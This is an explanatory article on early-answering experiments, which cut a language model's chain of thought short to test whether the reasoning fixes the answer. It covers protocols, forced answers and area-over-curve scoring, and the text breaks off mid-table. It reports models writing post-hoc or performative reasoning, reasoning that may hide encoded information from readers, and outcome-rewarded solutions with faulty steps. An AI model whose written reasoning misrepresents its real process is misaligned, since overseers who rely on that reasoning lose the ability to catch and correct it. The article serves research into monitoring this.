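# Early-answering experiments: cutting a language model's written reasoning short to see when its answer is fixed

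## What an early-answering experiment asks

An early-answering experiment tests whether the reasoning a language model writes before an answer affects that answer. The experimenter takes a finished piece of reasoning, cuts it off after each step, and makes the model answer from the part that remains. If the model gives the same answer with half of the reasoning missing, the missing half probably did little to produce it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed the experiment as one of four checks on whether such reasoning is a reliable account of how a model reached its answer.

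### Chain of thought

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, using all the text so far to compute which token is likely to come next. Chain of thought (CoT) is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the practice started in 2022 as a prompting trick. People got better answers to simple logic and maths problems when they showed a model examples of written-out reasoning or asked it to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have also trained reasoning models, which write a long, separate block of thinking before they answer, without being asked.

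A model writes its reasoning before its answer, but that order doesn't show that the answer came from the reasoning. When the model produces its answer, its input contains both the question and the reasoning, and nothing in its design requires it to use the reasoning. It can compute the answer directly from the question, as it would if there were no written reasoning. In that case, the reasoning makes sense and reaches the same answer, but the answer doesn't depend on it. Lanham and colleagues wrote of this order that "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had already cautioned that most of a model's reasoning happens in the activations of its neural network (the numbers that pass between its layers), and that the written version need not represent it.

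More recent work gives the same warning. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) penalised unfaithful reasoning to try to make answers depend on the text. They found that the answers were often still causally independent of it, even when the reasoning was long and looked strategic. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends continuing to use chain of thought for communication, but not treating it as a sufficient explanation until a further check has confirmed it. Early answering is one such check, and it is easy to run because it only requires feeding text to a model and reading its output.

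### Faithfulness and post-hoc reasoning

Such a check is meant to establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, described a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and the 2023 paper adopted their wording. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Their example is a judge who receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's real grounds. For that judge, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Chain of thought is especially prone to this problem because language models are good at producing fluent, reasonable-sounding text.

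Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines help to explain why early answering has the form it has:

- Human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in a test of faithfulness. Someone who understood the model well enough to judge would have no need of the explanation, so what human ratings measure is plausibility.
- The test should not rest on correct answers that humans supply, since people need to be able to interpret a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

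Early answering satisfies both. Nobody rates the reasoning, and the experimenter compares the model's answer after a cut with its answer after the full reasoning, whether or not either is right. Among the older methods in their survey, it most resembles erasure, in which researchers delete the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important and check whether the decision changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input where it doesn't match the real process. They thought it more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. Early answering suits that kind of question because it gives a rate for a particular model on a particular task.

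An early-answering experiment tests whether reasoning is post hoc, meaning that the model wrote it when its conclusion was already certain, so it measures faithfulness only indirectly. Suppose that a model asked to pick the mammal from a list of four animals would choose "whale" without reasoning. Asked to think step by step, it may still write three sentences about lungs and milk. Those sentences are post hoc, but they could be faithful if the features they mention are the ones that led the network to choose the whale. Conversely, reasoning that does affect the answer can be unfaithful if it leaves out other influences. Lanham and colleagues accepted both points but ran the test anyway, because there is no strong reason to believe that reasoning is faithful when it does not change the answer, and when it does, it has fewer ways of being unfaithful.

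### Process and outcome supervision

Whether reasoning drives the answer matters most to people who want to supervise a model through its reasoning. Outcome supervision judges or rewards a model for its final answer only. Process supervision judges or rewards it for its individual reasoning steps. The textbook-style definitions in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) make the difference exact. For a question $q$, reasoning steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and an answer $a$, the two rewards are

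$$R_{\text{outcome}} = V(q, a), \qquad R_{\text{process}} = r_1(q, s_1) + r_2(q, s_1, s_2) + \dots + r_n(q, s_1, \dots, s_n).$$

Here $V$ is 1 if a checking program accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The process reward is the sum of the scores $r_i$ for each step, given the question and the steps so far.

Outcome supervision, which trains a model only on whether its final answers are correct, is easy to use when a program can check those answers. But it doesn't show which step went wrong, and it can reward bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. A model trained with outcome supervision wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and gave the right answer, 12.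 Across the test set, outcome supervision led to wrong final answers about as often as training a model to imitate human solutions step by step (23.5% against 22.3%). But 19.8% of its solutions with correct answers contained a faulty step, against 11.4% for the imitating model. This second difference is less certain than it looks, because the ranges that Uesato and colleagues reported to allow for disagreement between raters overlap a good deal.

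Process supervision costs more because people usually have to read the steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI had human labellers mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, which produced some 800,000 labels over 75,000 solutions to competition-style maths problems. The paper gives three reasons to accept the expense: process supervision shows exactly where an error occurs, is easier for people to interpret, and more directly rewards a model for reasoning in a way that humans endorse.

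The difficulty lies in that last reason. The answer $a$ appears in none of the terms added in the formula for the process reward, so the reward can bear on the answer only through some connection between the steps and the answer. A supervisor who approves a step naturally assumes that it helped to produce what came after it. If the answer was certain before the model wrote a word, the supervisor has approved steps that did not produce it. Some uses of step scores don't require the steps to have produced the answer. Lightman and colleagues used theirs to pick the best of many finished solutions, which requires only that good steps and right answers tend to occur together. But somebody who reads the steps to catch a bad motive or a dangerous plan needs more than a correlation. The problem matters more now because models that score individual steps have become a central component of test-time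 scaling (spending more computation at the moment of answering), according to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Where the experiment comes from

The experiment grew out of this second, safety-minded use of reasoning. On 3 August 2022, Tamera Lanham published an online post, *Externalized reasoning oversight*, proposing to make language models think out loud and to use their reasoning to oversee them. If the approach worked, overseers could detect a model reasoning towards deception or the pursuit of power and step in before it acted. Her plan required tests of whether written reasoning is responsible for the conclusion, models that pass those tests, and tools for overseeing the reasoning of such models. She also noted a practical advantage of written reasoning: researchers can edit it and see whether the answer changes.

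The July 2023 paper with Lanham as lead author took up the first part of that plan with four tests, each meant to rule out one way in which reasoning can be unfaithful. Early answering cuts the reasoning short, and adding mistakes puts an error into one step and lets the model continue. Both test for post-hoc reasoning. The filler-token test replaces the reasoning with rows of dots to check whether the model benefits merely from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning to check whether the wording carries hidden information that a human reader would miss.

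Lanham and colleagues did not claim that passing all of their tests would prove reasoning faithful. They had no independent view of the model's internal process to compare with the text, and they could not be sure they had thought of every way the two could differ. Their categories have held up reasonably well. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes encoded reasoning, which is the hidden-information worry under nearly the same name, and internalized reasoning, in which the model does some or all of the work in computations that leave no trace in the text. So far researchers have demonstrated internalized reasoning, in that paper's sense, only in models they had heavily retrained to exhibit it.

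### The experiment on a single question

One of the 2023 paper's examples comes from AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra word problems. Of all Huhulians (an invented people), 30% own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The question is what percentage of Huhulians own at least four, and the options are 0.084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%. The model wrote four sentences, each of which counts as one step: that 30% own at least one television, that 24% of those own at least four, that 0.24 × 0.3 gives 7.2%, and that the correct choice is D. The experimenter makes the model answer with none of this reasoning, then with only the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on up to the full text. Each answer is called a forced answer, because the model may not reason any further before giving it, and the forced answer with none of the reasoning is the no-reasoning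 answer. If the model chooses 24% until the multiplication appears and 7.2% from then on, the written calculation evidently mattered. If it chooses 7.2% at every cut, even with no reasoning, it could reach the answer without writing anything, and the four sentences look post hoc. A single question can mislead, since a guess among five options is right one time in five. The experimenter therefore repeats the procedure over many questions and many samples of reasoning and reports the same-answer rate, which is the share of cut samples whose forced answer equals the answer after the full reasoning.

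Lanham and colleagues found that the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer less than 10% of the time on easy science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra.

Anyone who wants to run the experiment, or to judge somebody else's, has the following questions to settle, and it is easiest to take them in this order:

1. How should one collect the reasoning, where does one step end and the next begin, and what stops the model from reasoning further at a cut?
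2. How do the forced answers become a curve, and the curve a single score? The usual score is the area over the curve (AOC), which is higher when the answer depends on more of the reasoning.
3. Why do tasks differ so much? A low score may have more to do with easy questions than with any defect in the reasoning.
4. Does a result for one model carry over to a larger or more able one?
5. When is an unchanged answer good evidence that the reasoning was post hoc, and what do the companion tests add?
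6. Can a different way of prompting or training a model make its answers depend more on what it writes?
7. How much weight can a supervisor put on the steps, given the result?

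## Collecting the reasoning, cutting it and forcing an answer

Lanham and colleagues set the basic design for early-answering experiments in 2023. Later researchers have kept it but changed some details, mostly because reasoning models write much more text and put it in a thinking block that the experimenter has to close.

### The 2023 protocol

Lanham and colleagues used a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). Its developers had trained it to be a helpful assistant using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects including school science, algebra, logic and common misconceptions.

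The researchers gave the model a question and its answer options, began its reply with "Let's think step by step", and had it continue from there. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, drawing each token at random according to its probability so that the samples would differ. A temperature of 0.8 made the likelier tokens even more likely to be drawn, and a top-p of 0.95 excluded the least likely tokens, which together held the last 5% of the probability. A standard program then split each sample into sentences, which served as the steps. The samples had a mean of four sentences, and 89% had between three and six.

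A sample of $n$ sentences gives $n+1$ versions, from the empty text up to the full reasoning. Each version replaces the original reasoning in the prompt and is followed by a fixed final user turn, "Given all of the above, what's the single, most likely answer?", and the opening of the model's reply, "The single, most likely answer is". Only the answer letter is left, so the researchers read the probability of each letter directly from the model's next-token prediction, without needing the model to write it.

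The final turn is identical at every cut, so a difference between two forced answers comes from the reasoning that remains. The model has no room to reason further, and nobody has to interpret a free-form reply. Short reasoning requires only modest computation. A sample with four sentences needs five forced answers, which comes to about 500 per question. Even so, when Lanham and colleagues compared models of many sizes, they ran only the cut that removes all the reasoning, to save computation.

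### The television question, cut by cut

The four sentences about Huhulians and their televisions show what each cut tests. Lanham and colleagues printed the reasoning but not the forced answer after each cut, so the answers in the last column are illustrative.

| Sentences kept | What the last kept sentence adds | What the model still has to do | Forced answer (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Find the two percentages in the question, multiply them, match the result to an option | (B) 24% |
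| 1 | 30% own at least one television | The same | (B) 24% |
| 2 | 24% of those own at least four | The same, with both percentages now restated | (B) 24% |
| 3 | The multiplication and its result, 7.2% | Find the letter that goes with 7.2% | (D) 7.2% |
| 4 | The choice of (D) | Copy the letter | (D) 7.2% |

The first two sentences only repeat the question. If the forced answer changed between the zero-sentence and two-sentence cuts, new information couldn't be the reason, though the restatement might have helped the model focus on the right numbers. The figure 7.2% first appears in the reasoning at the three-sentence cut, but it is in the list of options from the start, so a model can pick it without calculating anything. The letter (D) first appears as the chosen answer at the four-sentence cut.

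At that last cut the model can copy the answer, so agreement there is almost worthless as evidence. Lanham and colleagues noted that their model almost always stated its final answer in the last steps, so they avoided paraphrasing whole samples in their rewording test. Reasoning models often state the answer within their thinking too. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B, two open models from Alibaba, ended their thinking with a boxed answer 87% of the time on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The box is the notation in which maths benchmarks expect final answers.

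The remedy is to record which sentence first contains the answer in each sample, and to analyze the cuts before that sentence separately. In the television example, those are the cuts at zero, one and two sentences. For multiple-choice questions, it helps to record where the value and the letter each first appear, since a model that has the value only needs to look up the letter. The section on post-hoc reasoning discusses to what extent an answer that stays the same after cutting was simply read off the text.

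### Whose reasoning, and which answer to compare with

The reasoning should be the model's own, even though it may be worse than a reference solution, because the experiment is meant to find any steps in it that do nothing. Cutting up a reference solution, such as the worked answer that comes with a set of maths problems, would give every model the same correct text, but it would measure how much of somebody else's argument a model needs before it can finish the problem.

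Experimenters must also choose which answer to compare the forced answers with. *Drop the Act* (2026), which trains models to stop writing once they can answer, uses the correct answer instead of the model's own. It counts every step after the point where the correct answer can first be extracted as performative, or written for show. This is convenient in training, where a checking program already has the right answers. It works poorly for measuring post-hoc reasoning, because a model that settles on a wrong answer in its first sentence never reaches that point. *Drop the Act* gives these samples a score of zero by convention, and warns that this doesn't make their reasoning faithful. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, kept the 2023 comparison with the model's own answer so that correctness would not distort the result.

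A model's answer can vary from one run to the next, which matters more when there are few samples. To deal with this, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares an answer forced without any reasoning to the most common answer across runs where the model reasoned freely. The two matched on 67% of its test set of forecasting questions. This comparison is steadier, but it shows whether reasoning usually matters for a question, while the 2023 version shows whether a particular piece of reasoning mattered to the answer that followed it.

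Long reasoning also limits the number of samples, because a sample with 200 sentences needs 201 forced answers, each computed from a long text. Scalena and colleagues drew 16 samples per question from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They drew 8 from each of their other two models and analysed up to 4 of those. These are far fewer than the 100 samples in the 2023 protocol.

Scalena and colleagues wanted to find the point at which useful reasoning fixes the answer, so they dropped samples where the model answered correctly without reasoning, and samples where the reasoning raised the model's confidence by less than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This filter suits their purpose, and they acknowledged that it biases the sample towards problems where reasoning helps. But it is unsuitable for measuring how often reasoning is post hoc, because it removes the clearest cases. When judging an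 experiment of this kind, it helps to know what share of the original samples was kept.

### Where to cut

Most researchers cut after each sentence, including Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. A sentence usually makes one claim, so the result applies to something a reader can recognise and judge. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead cut the thinking of DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B into paragraphs, at each blank line. Cutting by paragraph requires fewer forced answers, which helps when the thinking is long, but it shows less precisely where the answer becomes fixed.

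Even cutting between sentences can be too coarse. The third sentence about the Huhulians contains the numbers to multiply, their product and its conversion into a percentage, so a change of answer there doesn't show whether the set-up of the calculation or its result was responsible. Scalena and colleagues accepted that a model may settle on its answer mid-sentence, and treated their reported positions as upper bounds. The sentence splitter also needs checking, because one that breaks at every full stop would split 0.24 in two.

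It is usually better to cut at sentence boundaries and convert the positions into percentages afterwards for plotting. Boppana and colleagues did something similar, cutting by paragraph and then averaging over bands of 5% of the reasoning's length. Cutting at fixed percentages of the length looks simpler, particularly for comparing samples of different lengths, but the cut can land in the middle of a calculation. In the television example, a cut at half of the characters ends with "So 24% of 30%," just before the multiplication. Scalena and colleagues tried fixed cuts at between 50% and 95% of the reasoning to save computation on MATH-500, and accuracy fell from 80% with the full reasoning to as low as 57%. They did much better by training a small classifier to detect from the model's activations when the answer had settled, since samples settle at very different points.

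### Ending the thinking block of a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes its thinking between a start marker and an end marker. If the experimenter cuts the thinking short and lets the model continue, it will keep thinking. The usual solution is to insert the end marker at the cut, followed by the beginning of an answer. Datta and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models. Scalena and colleagues rebuilt the whole sequence with each model's own markers, which differ between developers, and added "Therefore, the final answer is" with an opened box, so that the model would write its answer next.

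How the answer begins matters because the end-of-thinking marker alone may not stop the reasoning. Koh and colleagues studied four open reasoning models on four sets of maths problems and on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. They were studying DEER and DynaSoR, two published methods that stop a model's thinking early to save computation, rather than testing faithfulness. At the stopping point they inserted the end marker and let the model write its answer freely. In many cases the model went on reasoning and wrote a second end marker before it answered. With DEER this happened in 1.3% of samples for Qwen3-14B, 16.3% for R1-Distill-14B (a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning) and 33.9% for QwQ-32B. It never happened when a model had ended its thinking by itself.

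For R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500, second markers were rare when the cut removed less than a fifth of the thinking, but appeared in about 40% of samples when it removed more than nine-tenths. In an early-answering experiment, this failure would therefore be most common at the earliest cuts, which are the ones that show whether the model needed its reasoning.

Koh and colleagues also found evidence that this extra reasoning improves accuracy. On 99 MATH-500 problems where R1-Distill-14B had kept reasoning after the inserted marker, it got 91.9% right. They then strengthened the model's attention to the marker, meaning the weight its network gives that token when computing the next one. The model stopped properly in about four-fifths of those cases, and its accuracy fell to 79.8%. They interpret this to mean that the continued reasoning had partly made up for what the cut removed. In an early-answering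 experiment, such continued reasoning would bring the model back to its original answer and raise the same-answer rate. Necessary reasoning would then look post hoc, because the model had redone it unnoticed after the marker.

Removing all the reasoning has the same problem even when the model doesn't write a second marker, because it can still reason in its answer. When Koh and colleagues gave the models an empty thinking block, Qwen3-14B's answers averaged about 2,900 tokens, compared with about 820 after its full thinking. An answer reached after that much text can't be treated as a "no-reasoning" answer. QwQ-32B wrote another end marker in 60.3% of cases. *OS-Pruner* (2026), another study of stopping reasoning early, found that several models also compensate with longer answers when their thinking ends very soon, whereas GPT-OSS-20B gave only a final answer when told to. It attributed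 the difference to how well developers had trained the models to follow instructions.

*OS-Pruner* also describes a case where the full thinking doesn't contain the answer. Given a polynomial to multiply out, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B went over the method in its thinking and did the multiplication only in the answer section. Comparing forced answers with the model's freely written answer would show a mismatch for this sample even with the full reasoning. The comparison answer should therefore come from the full reasoning followed by the same forced ending used after each cut, as Scalena and colleagues did.

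Koh and colleagues tried several simple ways to make the marker work. The results below are for R1-Distill-14B with DEER, averaged over the five question sets.

| What follows or accompanies the cut | Samples with a second end marker | Accuracy | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End marker only | 16.3% | 73.3% | 1,252 |
| A second end marker straight after the first | 4.4% | 73.3% | 761 |
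| A sentence before the marker announcing the final answer | 0.1% | 74.6% | 444 |
| An opened answer box after the marker | 1.6% | 74.2% | 136 |
| A ban on writing any further end marker | 0.0% | 69.4% | 2,189 |

The announcing sentence was "Based on the reasoning up until now, I will now present my final answer." It nearly eliminated second markers but still left room for an answer of several hundred tokens. The opened box gave much shorter answers, but it suits only tasks whose answers fit in a box. Banning the marker eliminated second markers, but it was the worst option because answers grew longer and less accurate. A low count of second markers therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning stopped.

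To catch the problem, an experimenter should check the length of the text after the cut, look for second end markers, and search the text for words such as "Wait", which reasoning models write when they go back over their work. With DEER, R1-Distill-1.5B wrote "Wait" in 29 of its answers and a second end marker in none of them, so counting markers alone would have missed the problem.

### Reading the answer

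For multiple-choice questions, the letter probabilities of the 2023 protocol remain the simplest option. Boppana and colleagues also used them, converting the model's raw scores for the four letters into probabilities that add up to one. These show how strongly the model favours each letter, so a slow drift from (B) to (D) becomes visible. But one letter always comes out ahead, even if the model is only guessing. And because the calculation ignores everything except the four letters, it can show a confident choice even when the model was about to write "Wait".

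The probability of a single token is a less reliable measure of confidence for open-ended answers than for multiple-choice letters. Scalena and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, but different answers can start with the same token. If the final answer is 49, its first token may be 4, which is also the first token of 420 and 406. A model about to answer 420 can therefore appear confident in 49. These collisions affected about 9% of samples overall, 11% to 12% on MATH-500 and almost none on the multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond. They affected 57% of samples for Google's Gemma 4 on AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition problems. Scalena and colleagues discarded the affected samples. Datta and colleagues also recorded the single most probable token on numerical questions, and relied on most answers being one token long.

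The alternative is to let the model write out its answer. Greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, gives one answer per cut, and nearly the same one on every run. Scalena and colleagues used it with a limit of 64 tokens, and *Drop the Act* also used it. However, it hides any change that doesn't alter the top choice. If a step raised the probability of the right answer from 5% to 45% but a wrong answer was still at 50%, the output would not change. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), which tests only answers given without any reasoning, notes that some commercial interfaces give varying answers even at a temperature of zero, which should make the output repeatable.

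Sampling the forced answer several times would show such shifts, but it takes several times the compute and adds noise of its own. Forced answers are noisy even without sampling. Datta and colleagues took the most probable option after every sentence and still found about three brief flips per sample on multiple-choice and numerical questions, where the answer changed and then changed back within three sentences. They therefore accepted a new answer only once it had lasted for a chosen number of sentences in a row. Suppose the forced answers run C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D. If an answer must last for two sentences, the single B is ignored and the change to D is accepted one sentence late. This helps to find when the answer settled. It is less suitable for the same-answer rate, because a flip at a given cut is part of what the experiment measures, so experimenters who smooth the answers should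 also report the unsmoothed results.

Free answers are much less likely than multiple-choice answers to match by luck, but they require a rule for when two answers count as the same. Scalena and colleagues standardised the text, so that "p-q" and "p - q" counted as equal, and then used a program that recognises 3/2 and 1.5 as the same number. For programming tasks, *Drop the Act* runs the forced code against test cases. Datta and colleagues had the hardest case, in which the answer was a search query. They turned each query into a vector representing its meaning and treated two queries as equal if the vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A lower threshold would make more forced answers match.

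Some models also fail to give an answer in the required form. For addition problems, Lanham and colleagues asked for a whole number between two tags, and left out their two smallest models because they didn't do this consistently. A rule for extracting answers can fail too. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) wrote a text-matching rule to find a model's recommendation in its reply. On 32 new cases, the rule disagreed with human labels 62.5% of the time, nearly always because it missed a recommendation. Jo replaced it with a language model as judge, which agreed with human labels in 62 of 64 test cases.

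The table sets these procedures side by side.

| Source | Where it cuts | What forces the answer | How it reads the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | After each sentence | A fixed question and the opening of a reply | Probability of each letter |
| Datta and colleagues | After each sentence | End marker and the opening of an answer | Most probable option or number; written-out search queries |
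| Boppana and colleagues | After each paragraph | A prompt inserted at the cut | Probabilities of the four letters |
| Scalena and colleagues | After each sentence | End marker and an opened box | Greedy decoding, up to 64 tokens |
| *Drop the Act* | At natural step boundaries | An instruction to stop and answer | Greedy decoding |
| *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* | Before any reasoning | A request for the answer only | Temperature 0, up to 50 tokens |

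Each of these ways of forcing an answer can affect the answer. Scalena and colleagues pointed out that the forcing text pushes the model to commit when it might have kept reasoning, so their results concern the answer it would give if stopped at that point. Asking for the answer alone may change how the model processes the question, according to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* The model also does a little extra computation when it processes the forcing text. Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers with predictions from a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Forced answers did relatively worse on smaller models, perhaps because those models would not have written the forcing prompt themselves. Experimenters can at least use the same wording at every cut and repeat part of the experiment with another wording to see whether the curve changes.

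### Answers lost to a token limit

Every experiment sets a limit on how many tokens the model may write. If the limit is too low, some samples end with no answer, and the way the experimenter counts them can produce a false result. Jo nearly published one. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo ran the question 210 times under five system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's question), with the model's thinking mode switched on and off.

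In the first full run, the limit was 1,024 tokens. With thinking on, the model recommended walking, the wrong answer, in 45% to 95% of runs, depending on the system prompt. This seemed better than without thinking, but 35 of the thinking runs contained no recommendation. Jo read them and found that 31 had hit the limit while the model was still thinking, so they didn't show it avoiding the mistake. Jo generated all the thinking runs again with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and none was cut off. The model now recommended walking in 85% to 100% of them, the same range as with thinking off. Thinking still had a small advantage of about five percentage points, with nine of the ten correct recommendations.

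Jo's study didn't cut reasoning on purpose, but an early-answering experiment can make the same error in two places. One is the token limit on the original reasoning, which can leave a sample that looks complete but stops before its conclusion. The answer that follows is then a poor baseline for judging the answers from earlier cuts. Scalena and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens and stored the model's output as tokens, which preserved the end markers, so they could tell whether the model had finished its thinking or reached the limit.

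A tight token limit on the forced answer makes it easy to spot a model that goes on reasoning after the cut, because it runs out of tokens and leaves a blank. The experimenter then has to decide how to count the blanks. Scalena and colleagues treated a missing answer as different from the final one, which makes the model look as if it needed more of its reasoning than it did. Dropping the blanks can distort the result in the other direction. If 60 of 100 forced answers at one cut match the final answer, 10 differ and 30 are missing, the same-answer rate is 60% when missing answers count as different and 86% when they are dropped. Which rate is closer to the truth depends on why the 30 are missing, so the results should include the number of missing answers at each cut. If many of them are unfinished reasoning, it is better to force the answer more firmly and rerun those cuts than to choose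 between the two percentages.

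## Computing the same-answer curve and the area over it

Forcing an answer at each cut gives a row of answers for each sample of reasoning. In the example of the Huhulians and their televisions, the row was B, B, B, D, D. To turn thousands of such rows into one score, the experimenter counts how many answers at each cut match the final answer, measures the area above the resulting curve, and combines samples of different lengths. Choices in these steps can change the score by a fifth or more even when the model's answers stay the same, so a published score means little unless the reader knows how the researchers computed it.

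### The same-answer rate and its curve

Take all the samples whose reasoning has exactly $n$ steps, and let $N_n$ be their number. Write $a_j(k)$ for the model's forced answer on sample $j$ when it sees only the first $k$ steps. The same-answer rate at cut $k$ is

$$S_n(k) = \frac{1}{N_n}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\left[a_j(k) = a_j(n)\right],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. $S_n(0)$ compares the no-reasoning answer with the answer after the full reasoning. $S_n(n)$ is always 100%, because it compares an answer with itself. The same-answer curve is the plot of these rates against the share of steps kept, $k/n$. Four-step samples therefore have points at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning.

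The curve ends at 100% only if the comparison answer is also a forced answer. If the model writes the comparison answer freely, the curve might end at, say, 96% for reasons unrelated to the cuts.

### The area for one reasoning length

The area over the curve (AOC) for samples of one length is the area between the curve and the 100% line, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. If every forced answer matches the final one, the AOC is 0. Let $g_k = 1 - S_n(k)$ be the gap at cut $k$. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the area above them:

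$$\text{AOC}_n = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{g_0}{2} + g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_{n-1} + \frac{g_n}{2}\right), \qquad g_n = 0.$$

The gap at the no-reasoning cut counts half because it borders only one interval. Here is an illustrative set of rates for four-step samples:

| Steps kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-answer rate | 40% | 45% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Gap | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |

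Reasonable ways of calculating the area over the curve can give different results. The trapezoid rule gives (0.30 + 0.55 + 0.40 + 0.10) / 4, or 0.34. Averaging the gaps at the first four cuts gives 1.65 / 4, or 0.41. Leaving out the no-reasoning cut and averaging the other four gaps, including the zero at the end, gives 0.26.

The simple average exceeds the trapezoid result by exactly $g_0/(2n)$, which is 0.075 in this example. For a reasoning model that writes 200 sentences, the difference would be 0.0015 with the same opening gap. The choice of method therefore matters most for short reasoning, such as the four-sentence samples in the original experiment.

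Lanham and colleagues explain how they weighted samples of different lengths, but neither the main text nor the appendices of their paper state which rule they used to compute the area. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) does state its rule, a trapezoidal sum between the curve and a horizontal line at 100. The two papers came out at the same time and share many authors, including Lanham, so it is reasonable to guess that both used the trapezoid rule. Anyone who repeats Lanham and colleagues' experiment and gets scores a fifth higher than the published ones should check the rule before concluding that the models differ.

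A published AOC should come with its curve, even when the rule is stated, because curves with different shapes can have the same AOC. If the same-answer rate were 61% at each of the first four cuts and then jumped to 100%, the trapezoid rule would give 0.34, the same as in the example above. The first three steps would have had no effect on the rate, and the whole change would come from the last sentence, which usually states the answer. In the example above, most of the rise comes earlier, while the model is still working.

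### Combining different lengths

Samples of reasoning vary in length, and a cut after two steps removes a third of a three-step sample but two-thirds of a six-step one. Lanham and colleagues computed an AOC for each length separately and added the results, weighting each by the share of samples with that length:

$$\text{AOC} = \sum_n w_n\,\text{AOC}_n, \qquad w_n = \frac{N_n}{N},$$

where $N$ is the total number of samples. The next table applies this to two invented tasks. For samples of any given length, the two tasks have the same AOC, but the model writes longer reasoning on task B.

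| Steps in the sample | AOC for that length | Share of samples, task A | Share of samples, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 30% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.34 | 35% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 20% | 35% |
| 6 | 0.46 | 15% | 30% |
| **Weighted AOC** | | **0.346** | **0.385** |

The unweighted average of the AOC over the four lengths is 0.365 for both tasks. The weighted scores differ only because the model wrote more long samples on task B, so it helps to publish the AOC for each length as well as the total.

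A simpler way to get exactly the weighted sum above is to compute an area for each sample, using a gap of 0 where its forced answer matches and 1 where it doesn't, and then average the areas over all the samples. The order of averaging makes no difference because the trapezoid rule only adds and divides gaps. The television row B, B, B, D, D has gaps of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so its area is 2.5 / 4, or 0.625. This method is easier for reasoning models, whose samples may nearly all have different lengths. Every sample counts equally. Lanham and colleagues drew 100 samples for each question, so every question counted equally too, but an experimenter who drops samples with missing answers gives less weight to the questions that lost the most samples.

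Readers can't recompute the 2023 scores exactly from the published curves. The scores include samples of every length, but Lanham and colleagues plotted curves only for samples with three to six sentences, which made up 89% of the total.

### The highest score a guessing model can reach

An AOC of 1 would require every forced answer to differ from the final one until the very end. This hardly ever happens with multiple-choice questions, because some forced answers match by chance. So it helps to know the highest AOC a model could get if its reasoning didn't help until the last step.

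Suppose that a question has $m$ options. At every cut before the full text, the model picks one of them at random, each with equal probability. After the last step, it gives the answer stated there. A random pick matches the final answer with probability $1/m$, so the expected gap is $1 - 1/m$ at cuts $0$ to $n-1$ and zero at cut $n$. The trapezoid rule then gives

$$\text{AOC}_{\text{guess}} = \frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)\left(\frac{1}{2} + (n-1)\right) = \left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{2n}\right).$$

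With four steps, this is 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70 for five options and 0.50 × 0.875 = 0.44 for two.

| Options | 3 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
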